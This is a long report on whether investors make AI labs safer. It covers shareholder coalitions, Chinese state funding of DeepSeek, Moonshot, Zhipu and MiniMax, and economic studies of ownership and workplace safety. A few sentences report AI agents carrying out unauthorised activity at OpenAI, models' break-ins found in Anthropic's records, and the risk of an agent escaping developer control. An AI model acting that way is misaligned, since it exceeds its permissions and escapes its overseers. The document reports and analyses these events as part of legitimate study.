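The best outcome data come from an investor coalition set up in 2022 by the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on social issues. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 members, which together managed $11.3 trillion. They include Zevin, Mercy and Vancity, which filed some of the 2026 proposals at Alphabet and Meta. PRI gave the coalition a human rights award in 2025.

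The investor coalition at first asked 44 technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. Within about 18 months, 19 had done so for the first time, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). Since 2024 the coalition has also asked how companies apply their principles. It asks for evidence of red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and asks whether an internal committee can veto a product.

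It's hard to know how many of the 19 companies acted because of the investors. The coalition launched two months before ChatGPT, while European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, so companies had other reasons to publish principles. The Alliance does not report how many similar companies published principles without any contact from the coalition. Some companies told the Alliance privately that the investors had prompted or sped up their decision. This is better evidence of influence than the timing, although the Alliance does not name those companies.

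| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Companies that published their first AI principles, 2022–24 | 19 of 44 |
| Companies that replied to investors in any way, 2022–25 | 52 of 76 |
| Companies that agreed to a virtual meeting | 31 of 76 |
| Companies with public AI principles, January 2026 | 77 of 200 |
| Companies that explained their internal AI governance | 24 of 200 |
| Companies that showed they had fully assessed AI's effects on human rights | 0 of 200 |

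The last three rows come from the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* and cover all the companies it assesses, including many that the investors never contacted. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 the year before.

The investors had least success with the companies closest to frontier AI. Meta and Nvidia did not respond, and Alphabet and Amazon did little more than acknowledge the investors' messages. Microsoft, the exception among the large American cloud companies, gave the investors access to its chief responsible AI officer. The list consisted mainly of large publicly traded companies and did not include OpenAI or Anthropic. The coalition has suggested that its members could help others put pressure on influential AI start-ups.

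Microsoft is also the clearest example of a company giving shareholders more than a statement of principles. After a group of shareholders worried that government agencies were using its products to violate human rights, Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate and published the findings. The investigation covered how customers used the technology but did not examine whether Microsoft should have released it.

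There is little evidence that investors have sold shares over AI safety. The Alliance's progress report counts replies, meetings and disclosures, but no sales. Norges Bank Investment Management did sell some new holdings after its own AI tools linked them to problems such as forced labour, corruption or fraud, RTÉ reported in February 2026. The best-documented refusal to invest on AI safety grounds is Wei Dai's decision, as an individual, not to invest in Anthropic. Funds may decline deals without announcing it.

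### Public questions for labs

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more demanding approach in their October 2026 paper. They want investors to put three questions to every lab and to publish which labs have answered:

1. Who inside the organisation can stop a model, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

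An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. If nobody has, the lab may say so instead. This would keep a lab from earning credit just for having a committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues are most interested in how many decisions changed after someone objected, because a high number of stops could mean either good supervision or careless earlier work.

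OpenAI could partly answer the first question. Kolter testified that his safety committee had requested two delays, which is some evidence that the committee uses its power. But he did not give dates, and the public heard his testimony only because Musk sued.

For the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues want labs to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to commit in advance to what that team must finish before the next step. The OpenAI incident illustrates why the timing matters. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Publishing the two durations would not prove a model safe, since a long review can still miss a serious problem.

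The paper argues that investors have bet on labs moving quickly, but that the largest funds still have reason to ask these questions because they own shares in the banks, hospitals and manufacturers that use AI as well as in the labs. If a model makes the same mistake at many of these companies, diversification won't protect the funds. A fund can also ask the questions without opposing its own investment, because they don't require a lab to slow down.

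The proposal is weakest when a lab refuses to answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest voting against its management or withholding money, but neither threat is strong against a lab that its founders control or that has more willing investors than it needs. Customers might have more leverage, since a hospital or bank has to defend decisions it makes with AI. The researchers accept that if customers, insurers and owners do not act on the answers, the first lab to publish them will bear the burden and gain nothing. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they could benefit if the idea spreads.

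### Are these policies for show?

Critics can point to the gap between what companies publish and what they do. Alphinity and CSIRO repeatedly found companies with frameworks for responsible AI but little evidence that anyone applied them. Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a procedure because it looks respectable and its staff carry on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect much the same response to their own questions, with every lab expressing support, most publishing something plausible that nobody can check, and markets then assuming that someone is handling the problem.

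If half of venture funds expect their own backers to ask about responsible AI, a questionnaire on the subject can help them raise money whether or not it ever leads them to reject a start-up. Companies that care only about appearances can also publish broad principles with little effort, which may be why many more have published principles than detailed assessments.

Supporters reply that outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it has never made. The World Benchmarking Alliance treats principles as a starting point, and its coalition began asking how companies used them after more companies had adopted them. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue for publication as a first step, because a lab can do it alone and without revealing technical secrets. They note that banks in New York began supervising one another by agreement long before the law required supervision.

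The Alliance's figures partly support this reply. The number of companies with a committee or similar body for AI ethics rose from 19 in 2023 to 41 in 2024, so some went beyond publishing principles. But after more than three years of pressure, none of the 200 companies could show a full human rights assessment, and the coalition had put its questions about vetoes and testing to few of the companies that train frontier models.

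## A comparison with China: state guidance funds and platform investors

In China, many of the funds that back AI labs belong to governments, which also regulate the labs and want the country to catch up with the United States. Pension funds and asset managers, by contrast, want a return on their shares, whatever else they ask a company about AI. Much of the Chinese labs' other outside money comes from large internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The Chinese labs Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek have drawn on these sources to different degrees, so comparing them gives some idea of whether a state shareholder changes what a lab does.

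### How guidance funds work

A state guidance fund uses government money to steer investment towards industries that officials want to develop. A ministry, province or city puts in part of the capital, and state companies, banks and private investors supply the rest. Some funds buy shares in companies directly, and others invest in venture funds whose managers choose the companies. Officials may want jobs, tax revenue or a domestic supply of chips as well as a profit.

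Local governments have usually required the funds they contribute to to invest in their own area. If a city contributes 200 million yuan and sets a multiple of 1.5, the fund's manager must invest 300 million yuan in companies there. A lab based elsewhere can help the manager meet the target by opening a subsidiary or research office in the city. The requirement became expensive as cities competed for the same companies, and in January 2025 the central government encouraged them to lower or drop it.

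Chinese venture deals, whether the money is state or private, also often include redemption rights, which require the company or its founder to buy back the investor's shares if the company misses a target, such as listing by a certain date. At 8% simple interest, an investor who put in 100 million yuan could demand 140 million after five years. The clause is much like the one OpenAI accepted in 2024, except that a founder may owe the money personally. Managers of state funds have an extra reason to enforce it, because officials can hold them responsible for losing public assets. A lab facing such a deadline has a reason not to delay a model that would bring in revenue.

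The Chinese state sometimes takes a tiny stake with unusual rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a state-controlled company bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The state mostly holds these shares in media and internet companies, where officials care about content. No golden share is publicly known at the four labs, though a state fund's reported deal with DeepSeek partly resembles one.

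### Alibaba, Tencent and overlapping investors

Alibaba and Tencent have much the same mixed interests as the American cloud companies that own shares in Anthropic. They rent out computing capacity, develop their own models and invest in competing labs. They also run shopping and messaging apps that can give a lab access to hundreds of millions of people. Both have backed Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. In 2024, Alibaba disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. Later funding rounds will have reduced that stake unless Alibaba bought more shares.

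Tencent, the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned phone company China Mobile, IDG Capital and the private equity firm CPE own shares in both DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* and China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). In theory, investors in both labs have less reason to want either one to cut corners. But they would need influence over the labs to act on this, and most of DeepSeek's early outside investors reportedly have no vote.

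### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek began in 2023 as the AI unit of High-Flyer, a hedge fund started by Liang Wenfeng, who still runs the lab. High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only source of capital until 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In June 2026 the lab raised about 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion.

The state's role in DeepSeek's funding was smaller than early reports suggested. Fortune (2026) reported in May that a government chip fund was the lead investor. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) later identified the founder, Liang, as the largest backer, with 20 billion yuan of his own money. A different state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, reportedly contributed 1 billion yuan, or 2% of the total.

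The reported terms gave Liang most of the control. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) summarises a report by the news site The Information, which cited two people with knowledge of the deal. Most outside investors put their money into a limited partnership that owns DeepSeek shares. Liang manages the partnership, so he decides how to vote the shares. The investors cannot sell for five years, but they get financial information early and can invest first in later rounds. Liang's team also insisted on checking who had supplied each fund's money.

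The table shows the reported payments and the share of DeepSeek each would have bought at Jiang's valuation of 400 billion yuan.

| Outside investor | Paid (yuan) | Share of DeepSeek | Vote | Five-year lock-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | 10bn | 2.5% | No | Yes |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5bn | 1.25% | No | Yes |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital | 3bn each | 0.75% each | No | Yes |
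| National AI fund | 1bn | 0.25% | Yes | No |

Reuters could not immediately verify these terms, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. But Bloomberg's sources also said that the state fund had received voting rights and Tencent and JD.com had not, according to Techmeme's *China's National AI Industry Investment Fund gained voting rights in DeepSeek*.

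The state fund cannot outvote Liang with a quarter of one percent. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to rewrite a company's charter or approve a merger, and Liang reportedly has an interest of 84.29%. That figure comes from 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site. The commentary also says Liang has 100% of the votes, which cannot be exactly right if the state fund has any. It describes the fund's vote as relating to computing power, which would give the state a say over chips but not necessarily over releases. It also notes that no official source has confirmed the terms.

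A direct stake may be useful to the state for other reasons. Shareholders in a Chinese limited company have a legal right to inspect its accounts and the minutes of its meetings, and executives may listen to a government fund even if it owns few shares. A contract could also give the fund a veto that nobody has reported.

### DeepSeek's second round

More state money had arrived by November. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the second round included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Company records examined by Yicai Global show that a new partnership for these investors owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, which was worth about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after the round. Tencent and funds backed by CATL each supplied about 9.6% of the money. China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7%.

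If the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, as earlier reports suggested, China Mobile paid about 8.1 billion, eight times what the National AI fund had paid in June. The fund's smaller investment reportedly came with a vote, but there is no report that China Mobile's did, so counting all state money together would be misleading. The records list the investors in the new partnership but not the terms on which they can influence its vote.

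Liang's stake would have fallen from 84.29% to about 70% if he bought nothing in the second round, still just above the two-thirds needed for major changes. Another round of similar size would take him below two-thirds, though his share of the votes could still exceed his ownership stake if he managed the partnerships.

### What DeepSeek's investors got for their money

Liang set more of the conditions than the investors did. According to 陈, people close to Liang say he firmly supports open publication of AI technology and used the five-year lock-up to find investors who did not want to cash out quickly. Jiang reports that Liang told investors DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and nothing else.

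Liang's control protects open release from investors who might prefer to charge for a closed model. It doesn't make the lab more careful, because outside investors could not stop him from publishing a dangerous model. Anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights. No investor is known to have asked for a say over safety testing.

Commercial pressure may return. The commentary on 虎嗅网 argues that free models draw away paying customers while DeepSeek's computing costs remain high. It also argues that investors and staff may leave when the lock-up ends. Yicai Global writes that attention has turned to whether the lab can deliver commercial results for its investors. If they are right, the terms have postponed a conflict over open release until about 2031.

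### Moonshot's move onshore

Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin co-founded in 2023, took money from Alibaba, Tencent and international investors before it brought in many state funds. In July 2026 a Shenzhen investment fund and a fund linked to China's national social security fund became registered shareholders, according to 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026). 格隆汇's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026) reports that the registered owners in September included Yang, his colleague Zhou Xinyu and the Shenzhen fund.

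Neither report gives percentages. Moonshot's registered capital rose from 1 million yuan to about 11.6 million between July and September as new shareholders joined and the company reorganised, so even exact July figures would be a poor guide to who holds the votes now. A public prospectus would normally list the largest stakes, but Moonshot filed for its Hong Kong listing confidentially.

Moonshot's reason for bringing in state funds is better documented than the size of their stakes. 杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*, relays a Financial Times report that Moonshot was restructuring and adding state-backed investors in the hope that regulators would approve a listing. It had previously raised dollars through an overseas company. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot unwound this structure after action by Chinese regulators. Moonshot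 had no trouble finding money elsewhere, so the state funds may have been valuable mainly for their connections.

Moonshot's investors do have some formal control. The company sent them a resolution to approve its listing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Yang had said about half a year earlier that he was in no hurry to list, as 赵 (2026) notes in *月之暗面完成股改 IPO进度加速 CEO杨植麟半年前还称短期不着急上市*. Investors wanting to sell might have changed his mind, but so might the company's need for computing capacity or its success that summer. Annualised revenue rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June.

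In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and on 27 July it let anyone download them. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the company had just raised $3.5 billion, after aiming for $1 billion to $2 billion, at a valuation of US$35 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The plan to give away the parameters evidently didn't deter investors, though they may have been paying for the model's ability rather than its openness. By September, Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to host Kimi, which could let it earn money from a model that others can run for free.

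The best-known investor demand on Yang came from backers of his earlier start-up, Recurrent AI, who brought an arbitration case over his decision to start Moonshot. It had nothing to do with releases. The backers' representative, Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures, said he mainly wanted a public apology from Yang's colleague Zhang Yutong and did not care about the shares, according to 每日新闻摘录's *追踪｜杨植麟“另起炉灶”之争，月之暗面未明之事* (2026). A person close to Moonshot replied that the investors had not believed in the company at first and now wanted part of it. Moonshot registered Zhang as a director in July 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记 市场主体类型变更为股份有限公司* (2026).

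### Zhipu and MiniMax after their listings

Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and is the closest of the four to the usual guidance-fund model. Investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu backed it in March 2025, as one would expect if each city wanted the company to do business there. But state money did not give any one government a majority. Before Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, its founders and shareholders who had agreed to vote with them controlled roughly a third of the votes. Its shares carry one vote each.

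MiniMax listed the same month and relied more on private investors. Alibaba owned about 14% before the listing, but the founder, Yan Junjie, has shares with extra votes. Hong Kong's rules limit such shares to ten votes each, and to one vote when shareholders elect independent directors or change the charter. Outside shareholders therefore have more say over independent directors at MiniMax than at Meta, where Zuckerberg's extra votes count in every board election.

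| Lab | Main sources of outside capital | Who holds the votes | Recent value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | City and state funds, platforms, public shareholders | Founders' group had about a third before listing | $66bn (September 2026) |
| Moonshot | Alibaba, Tencent, venture funds, recent state funds | Exact split not public | $50bn in a funding round under way in September 2026 |
| MiniMax | Alibaba, other private investors, public shareholders | Founder has extra votes | $17.7bn (June 2026) |
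| DeepSeek | High-Flyer until 2026, then platforms, industrial companies and state investors | Liang controls nearly all, by press accounts | $91.7bn (November 2026) |

Both Zhipu and MiniMax published model weights before listing and continued afterwards, so public shareholders did not immediately end the practice. But those shareholders had reasons to look closely at revenue. Jiang put Zhipu's market value at $95 billion in June, and by early September it had fallen by almost a third.

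### What regulators can do without owning shares

Chinese regulators can control a lab's products without owning shares in it. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services offered to the Chinese public to follow official limits on political content. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer.

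DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence that these controls do not depend on state ownership. In January 2025 its chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, although High-Flyer was then its only funder. Regulation can explain that refusal without a state shareholder. The other labs must also follow these rules whoever owns them, which makes it hard to judge the influence of state investors by comparing the labs' content controls.

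Regulators have also affected who owns the labs. Moonshot gave up its overseas structure to satisfy them and sought state investors while waiting for regulatory approval. If labs with more state shareholders turn out to be more obedient, the obedience may have led to the state investment, since a company already trying to please officials has a reason to invite state funds in.

The tests mainly check a model's answers for content such as banned political material, discrimination and invasions of privacy. They provide much less information about whether an AI agent could break into computer systems or escape its developers' control. The 2023 rules also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in China, so a lab that only publishes weights may face fewer requirements than one that runs a chatbot.

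### Does state capital make labs more cautious?

The clearest effect of state capital has been to make labs more local. Guidance funds ask in writing for local investment, and Moonshot moved its legal home to China while seeking state backing. A state investor could also make a lab more obedient by passing on officials' wishes before they become formal rules, but such conversations would rarely leave a public record.

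In theory, a government should be more cautious than an ordinary shareholder because it bears much of the harm from an accident. China's annual output is about 140 trillion yuan, so an accident that destroyed 0.1% of it would cost about 140 billion yuan, roughly 140 times what the National AI fund put into DeepSeek. Under the formula for a universal owner, a potential loss of that size would justify an expensive delay even if the delay lowered the risk only slightly.

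But a government also has reasons to move quickly that a pension fund does not. Officials may fear that a delay would leave China behind the United States in military or economic power, and American labs could undo much of the delay's safety benefit by continuing their own work. The managers of guidance funds have narrower incentives. They may lose their jobs over a failed investment, while the harm from a national disaster would extend far beyond their fund.

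The labs' public safety promises do not track state ownership either. Zhipu signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax, which had relied more on private money, joined later. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. Four companies are too few to rule out an effect, and a promise is weak evidence of careful testing. Still, no state fund is publicly known to have asked any of the four to delay a model, keep its weights private or test it for longer.

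## Statistical studies of investor pressure and safety in other industries

There are too few frontier labs for economists to compare what happens under different owners, but there are enough factories, restaurants, nursing homes and mines. The results from these industries conflict, as some investors made workplaces safer and others probably caused deaths.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

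A listed company's share price can fall sharply when its earnings narrowly miss analysts' forecasts. eBay's fell 22% after it missed the forecast for the fourth quarter of 2004 by one cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied whether workers get hurt when managers try to avoid such a miss. They compared firms that met or just beat their forecasts with firms that missed or comfortably beat them. Their data covered 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to an article they wrote.

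OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms, a rate roughly 12% higher. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the researchers' summary, links the extra injuries to heavier workloads and cuts to easily postponed spending, such as training. The link between earnings forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

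These patterns suggest that managers neglect safety less when injuries are expensive. But the study can't rule out other explanations. A badly run firm might struggle to meet analysts' forecasts and also maintain its machines poorly, even if its managers never thought about the forecasts.

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and discuss safety more on their earnings calls. Analysts could generally make managers more careful, even if a forecast that is barely within reach makes them less so.

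### How difference-in-differences works

Economists often deal with such problems by comparing changes instead of levels. In this invented example, an investor buys one group of factories, and nobody buys a similar group.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Before the purchase | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factories the investor bought | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Similar factories nobody bought | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
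| Difference | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Injuries at the purchased factories fell by 2 per 100 workers, but that overstates the investor's effect because safety was improving everywhere. Comparing the two groups only after the purchase gives a difference of 0.5, which understates the effect because the purchased factories started out more dangerous. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at the other factories from the change at the purchased ones, giving an estimate of 1.5 injuries prevented per 100 workers.

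This is correct only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the purchase. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the groups followed similar trends before it. Similar trends make the assumption more plausible, but an investor may still have picked factories that were about to improve.

### When private equity made workplaces safer

Private equity funds buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and typically sell them after three to seven years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplace safety improved at listed American companies that such funds bought between 1997 and 2007, although critics expect these funds to cut costs at workers' expense.

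They compared 395 workplaces at 114 of these companies with similarly sized workplaces in the same industries, from four years before each purchase to four years after. Injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees relative to the comparison group, or 11% to 15% of the earlier rate. The improvement began in the second year, which fits the time it takes to change how people work.

Cohn and colleagues also examined inspections by the federal safety agency, because new owners might have reported a smaller share of injuries. The chance that an inspector found a serious violation fell by 22% to 29%. Layoffs do not easily explain the improvement either, because the funds cut more jobs at workplaces that were already fairly safe.

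Part of the reason may be that buyouts freed public companies from stock market pressure. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders had traded often. A former private equity executive told the researchers that funds sometimes planned for two years of lower earnings, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Injury rates did not clearly change when funds bought companies that were already private, though that sample was small.

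*The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2014) better separates the effect of an owner from the owner's choice of which company to buy. It uses the results of surprise health inspections of Florida restaurants from 2002 to 2012, when private equity funds bought 94 chains with about 3,700 restaurants in the state. Many chains own some restaurants and license others to independent franchisees. Both kinds have the same brand and menu, but a chain's new owner has much less control over the franchisees.

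The restaurants that the chains owned directly improved much more than the others, which suggests that the funds had not merely picked chains that were about to improve. Bernstein, summarising the published version, says that violations fell by 25% overall within four years, and that most of the fall was in the violations most likely to make customers ill. The restaurants did this with slightly fewer employees. Deals led by partners who had run businesses, particularly restaurants, produced larger gains than deals led by former bankers.

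### When private equity cost lives

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity funds bought in 128 deals. They followed 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people. About one in six died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

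A difference-in-differences analysis found that deaths rose by only about 2% under private equity. But nursing homes admitted healthier patients after they were bought, which would hide some of the harm. To address this, Gupta and colleagues relied on people's tendency to choose a nearby home. For each patient, they measured how much closer the nearest private equity home was than the nearest alternative. This difference affects where patients go but has almost no relation to how ill they are, so it works somewhat like assigning some of them to private equity homes at random.

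Using this method, Gupta and colleagues estimate that going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised a patient's chance of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average. They calculate that this amounts to roughly 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. Strictly, the estimate applies only to patients who chose a home because it was close, although a further test suggested a similar average effect for others. The peer-reviewed version, published in 2024, has the same 11% figure.

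Care by nursing assistants, who do most of the daily work, fell by 3%. The homes hired more registered nurses, and the patients at greatest medical risk fared relatively better than the others. The homes' interest payments more than tripled. In one of the largest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the chain HCR ManorCare in 2007, mostly with debt, and sold its buildings four years later. The chain then had to pay rent as well as interest, and it entered bankruptcy in 2018.

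An earlier study used the same distance method on five chains in Ohio and found little sign of worse care, but it did not examine deaths. Later results are also mixed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) cites research finding that private equity ownership raised hospital complications by 25%. *Private Equity Buyouts and Employee Health* followed 56,000 Dutch employees and found no evidence that buyouts damaged their health, although the employees lost income and jobs.

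### Are companies safer without public shareholders?

In this research, private companies are the closest comparison to companies shielded from the stock market. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed 4,257 American coal mines, some of which moved between private and listed owners. Government inspectors grade each safety violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. Under listed owners, violations unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57%, while those most likely to cause one did not rise.

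Deaths rose too, by about 0.1 per mine per year, which is more than four times the average for all mines in the sample. The increase remained large after Gilje and Wittry excluded accidents that killed more than one miner. But only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, so a few companies could strongly affect the result. In a 2022 revision, Gilje and Wittry kept the main finding but no longer described the deterioration as dramatic.

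The safety gap between listed and privately owned mines appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. In those years, shareholders find it hard to tell bad luck from bad management, so managers have more reason to push for output. The gap also appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, so private owners may also have cared more about local people.

In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, a study not limited to mining, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. They found that listed firms had fewer injuries than comparable private ones, and attributed the difference to closer attention from journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed firms than at private ones. The online appendix gives unadjusted averages of 7.9 injuries per 100 employees at listed firms and 8.4 at private ones.

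The two studies' results may differ because inspectors visit some workplaces more often than others. They must inspect every underground coal mine at least four times a year, whoever owns it, so a stock market listing adds little scrutiny. Inspectors rarely visit most other workplaces, and regulators were more likely to make extra visits to listed firms.

Neither study tests founder control of the kind at Meta or Anthropic. The owner of a private mine is usually its main shareholder and may know the miners personally. A founder with most of the votes at a listed company is just as free from pressure by other shareholders, but may not have the same ties to the people who would get hurt.

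### What happens when engaged shareholders leave

In the mid-2010s, California ordered its public pension fund, CalPERS, to sell its shares in companies that mine thermal coal, which power stations burn. Norway's finance ministry gave a similar order to Norges Bank Investment Management, the fund that later published expectations on AI. Both funds were known for watching managers closely. The orders did not cover metallurgical coal, which is used to make steel, so Chen and Wittry (2026) used companies that mine it as the comparison group in *Production and Externalities*.

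After the funds left, thermal coal companies' mines produced more intensively and had more safety violations, while mines in the comparison group did not. The thermal coal companies also raised the earnings targets their managers had to meet to get a bonus. Chen and Wittry argue that companies rely more on such targets when nobody is watching managers directly, and that the targets encourage managers to neglect safety. They also found that when private coal companies listed their shares, production rose by 11% and violations by 33%, though less at companies with committed institutional shareholders, independent boards or unions.

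Chen and Wittry's results are some of the best evidence that engaged shareholders can reduce harm, because politicians, not the funds, decided on the sales. The results would be misleading if thermal coal companies faced other pressures at the same time, such as competition from natural gas. They also give investors who worry about safety a reason not to sell, because they suggest that selling can remove a useful check on managers. Berk and van Binsbergen calculated that selling barely raises a company's cost of capital. But CalPERS owned shares in companies where large shareholders had some influence, which few outside investors have at a frontier lab.

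### What decides whether investors help or hurt

| Setting | Who was at risk | What harm cost the owner | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurants under private equity | Customers | Fines, closures and lost business | Safer |
| Listed companies bought by private equity | Workers | Lost working time, fines, insurance and lawsuits | Safer |
| Nursing homes under private equity | Patients | Little, because three-quarters of revenue came from the government at fixed daily rates | More deaths |
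| Coal mines under listed owners | Miners | Usually little in fines: $2,300 a year at the median mine | More violations and deaths |

Measuring harm is not enough to prevent it. The government publishes quality ratings for nursing homes, but the ratings fell after private equity purchases, and earlier studies had found that patients hardly respond to these ratings. Mine inspectors record every violation they find, yet violations still rose. Owners improved safety where poor safety also cost them money. This pattern comes from comparing very different industries, and no single study tested it.

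How long a private equity fund keeps a business cannot be decisive on its own, because funds keep restaurants and nursing homes for similar periods. The previous owner's planning horizon may matter more. Five years is a long time for managers used to quarterly forecasts, but short for someone who expected to run a nursing home until retirement.

Debt seems to make safety and care worse. Injuries fell less after buyouts that added more debt, although Cohn and colleagues had incomplete data on this. The decline in nursing home care came mainly from homes with larger financial liabilities. But debt doesn't always outweigh better management, since the safer factories had also taken on a lot of debt.

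### How far frontier labs fit

AI labs resemble restaurants when a fault, such as a wrong answer or leaked data, harms a paying customer who can switch to a rival. Economic theory also predicts that investors will support more testing in these cases.

Anthropic's listing makes the research on earnings forecasts more relevant to it than to a private lab, and Google's revenue targets create similar pressure. Labs have less conventional debt than a typical company bought by private equity, but Anthropic's fixed payments for computing capacity can put pressure on it much as interest payments would.

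These studies apply poorly to the gravest dangers from AI. A cyberattack by an AI agent or a loss of control over a powerful model would mostly harm people who are neither customers nor staff, and who can't protect themselves by changing supplier or joining a union. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, in *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, found fewer injuries at companies that gave ordinary workers stock options, but those workers were protecting themselves from injury as well as protecting the value of their shares. Lab employees with valuable stock would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

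Labs also have no inspectors who grade hazards before anyone gets hurt, as coal mines do. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins only when it searched its own records after a rival's disclosure. Even good records of everyday faults might not reveal the largest risks. Under listed owners, the unlikely dangers in coal mines increased, but the most obvious ones did not. Investors could similarly make a lab's products more reliable while its managers ran a greater risk of a rare disaster.

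Waiting for more data would not settle the question soon either. Suppose each of five labs has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and investor pressure would double that chance. The probability of a decade with no catastrophe at any of the labs would be about 61% without the pressure and 36% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that investors had not doubled the risk.
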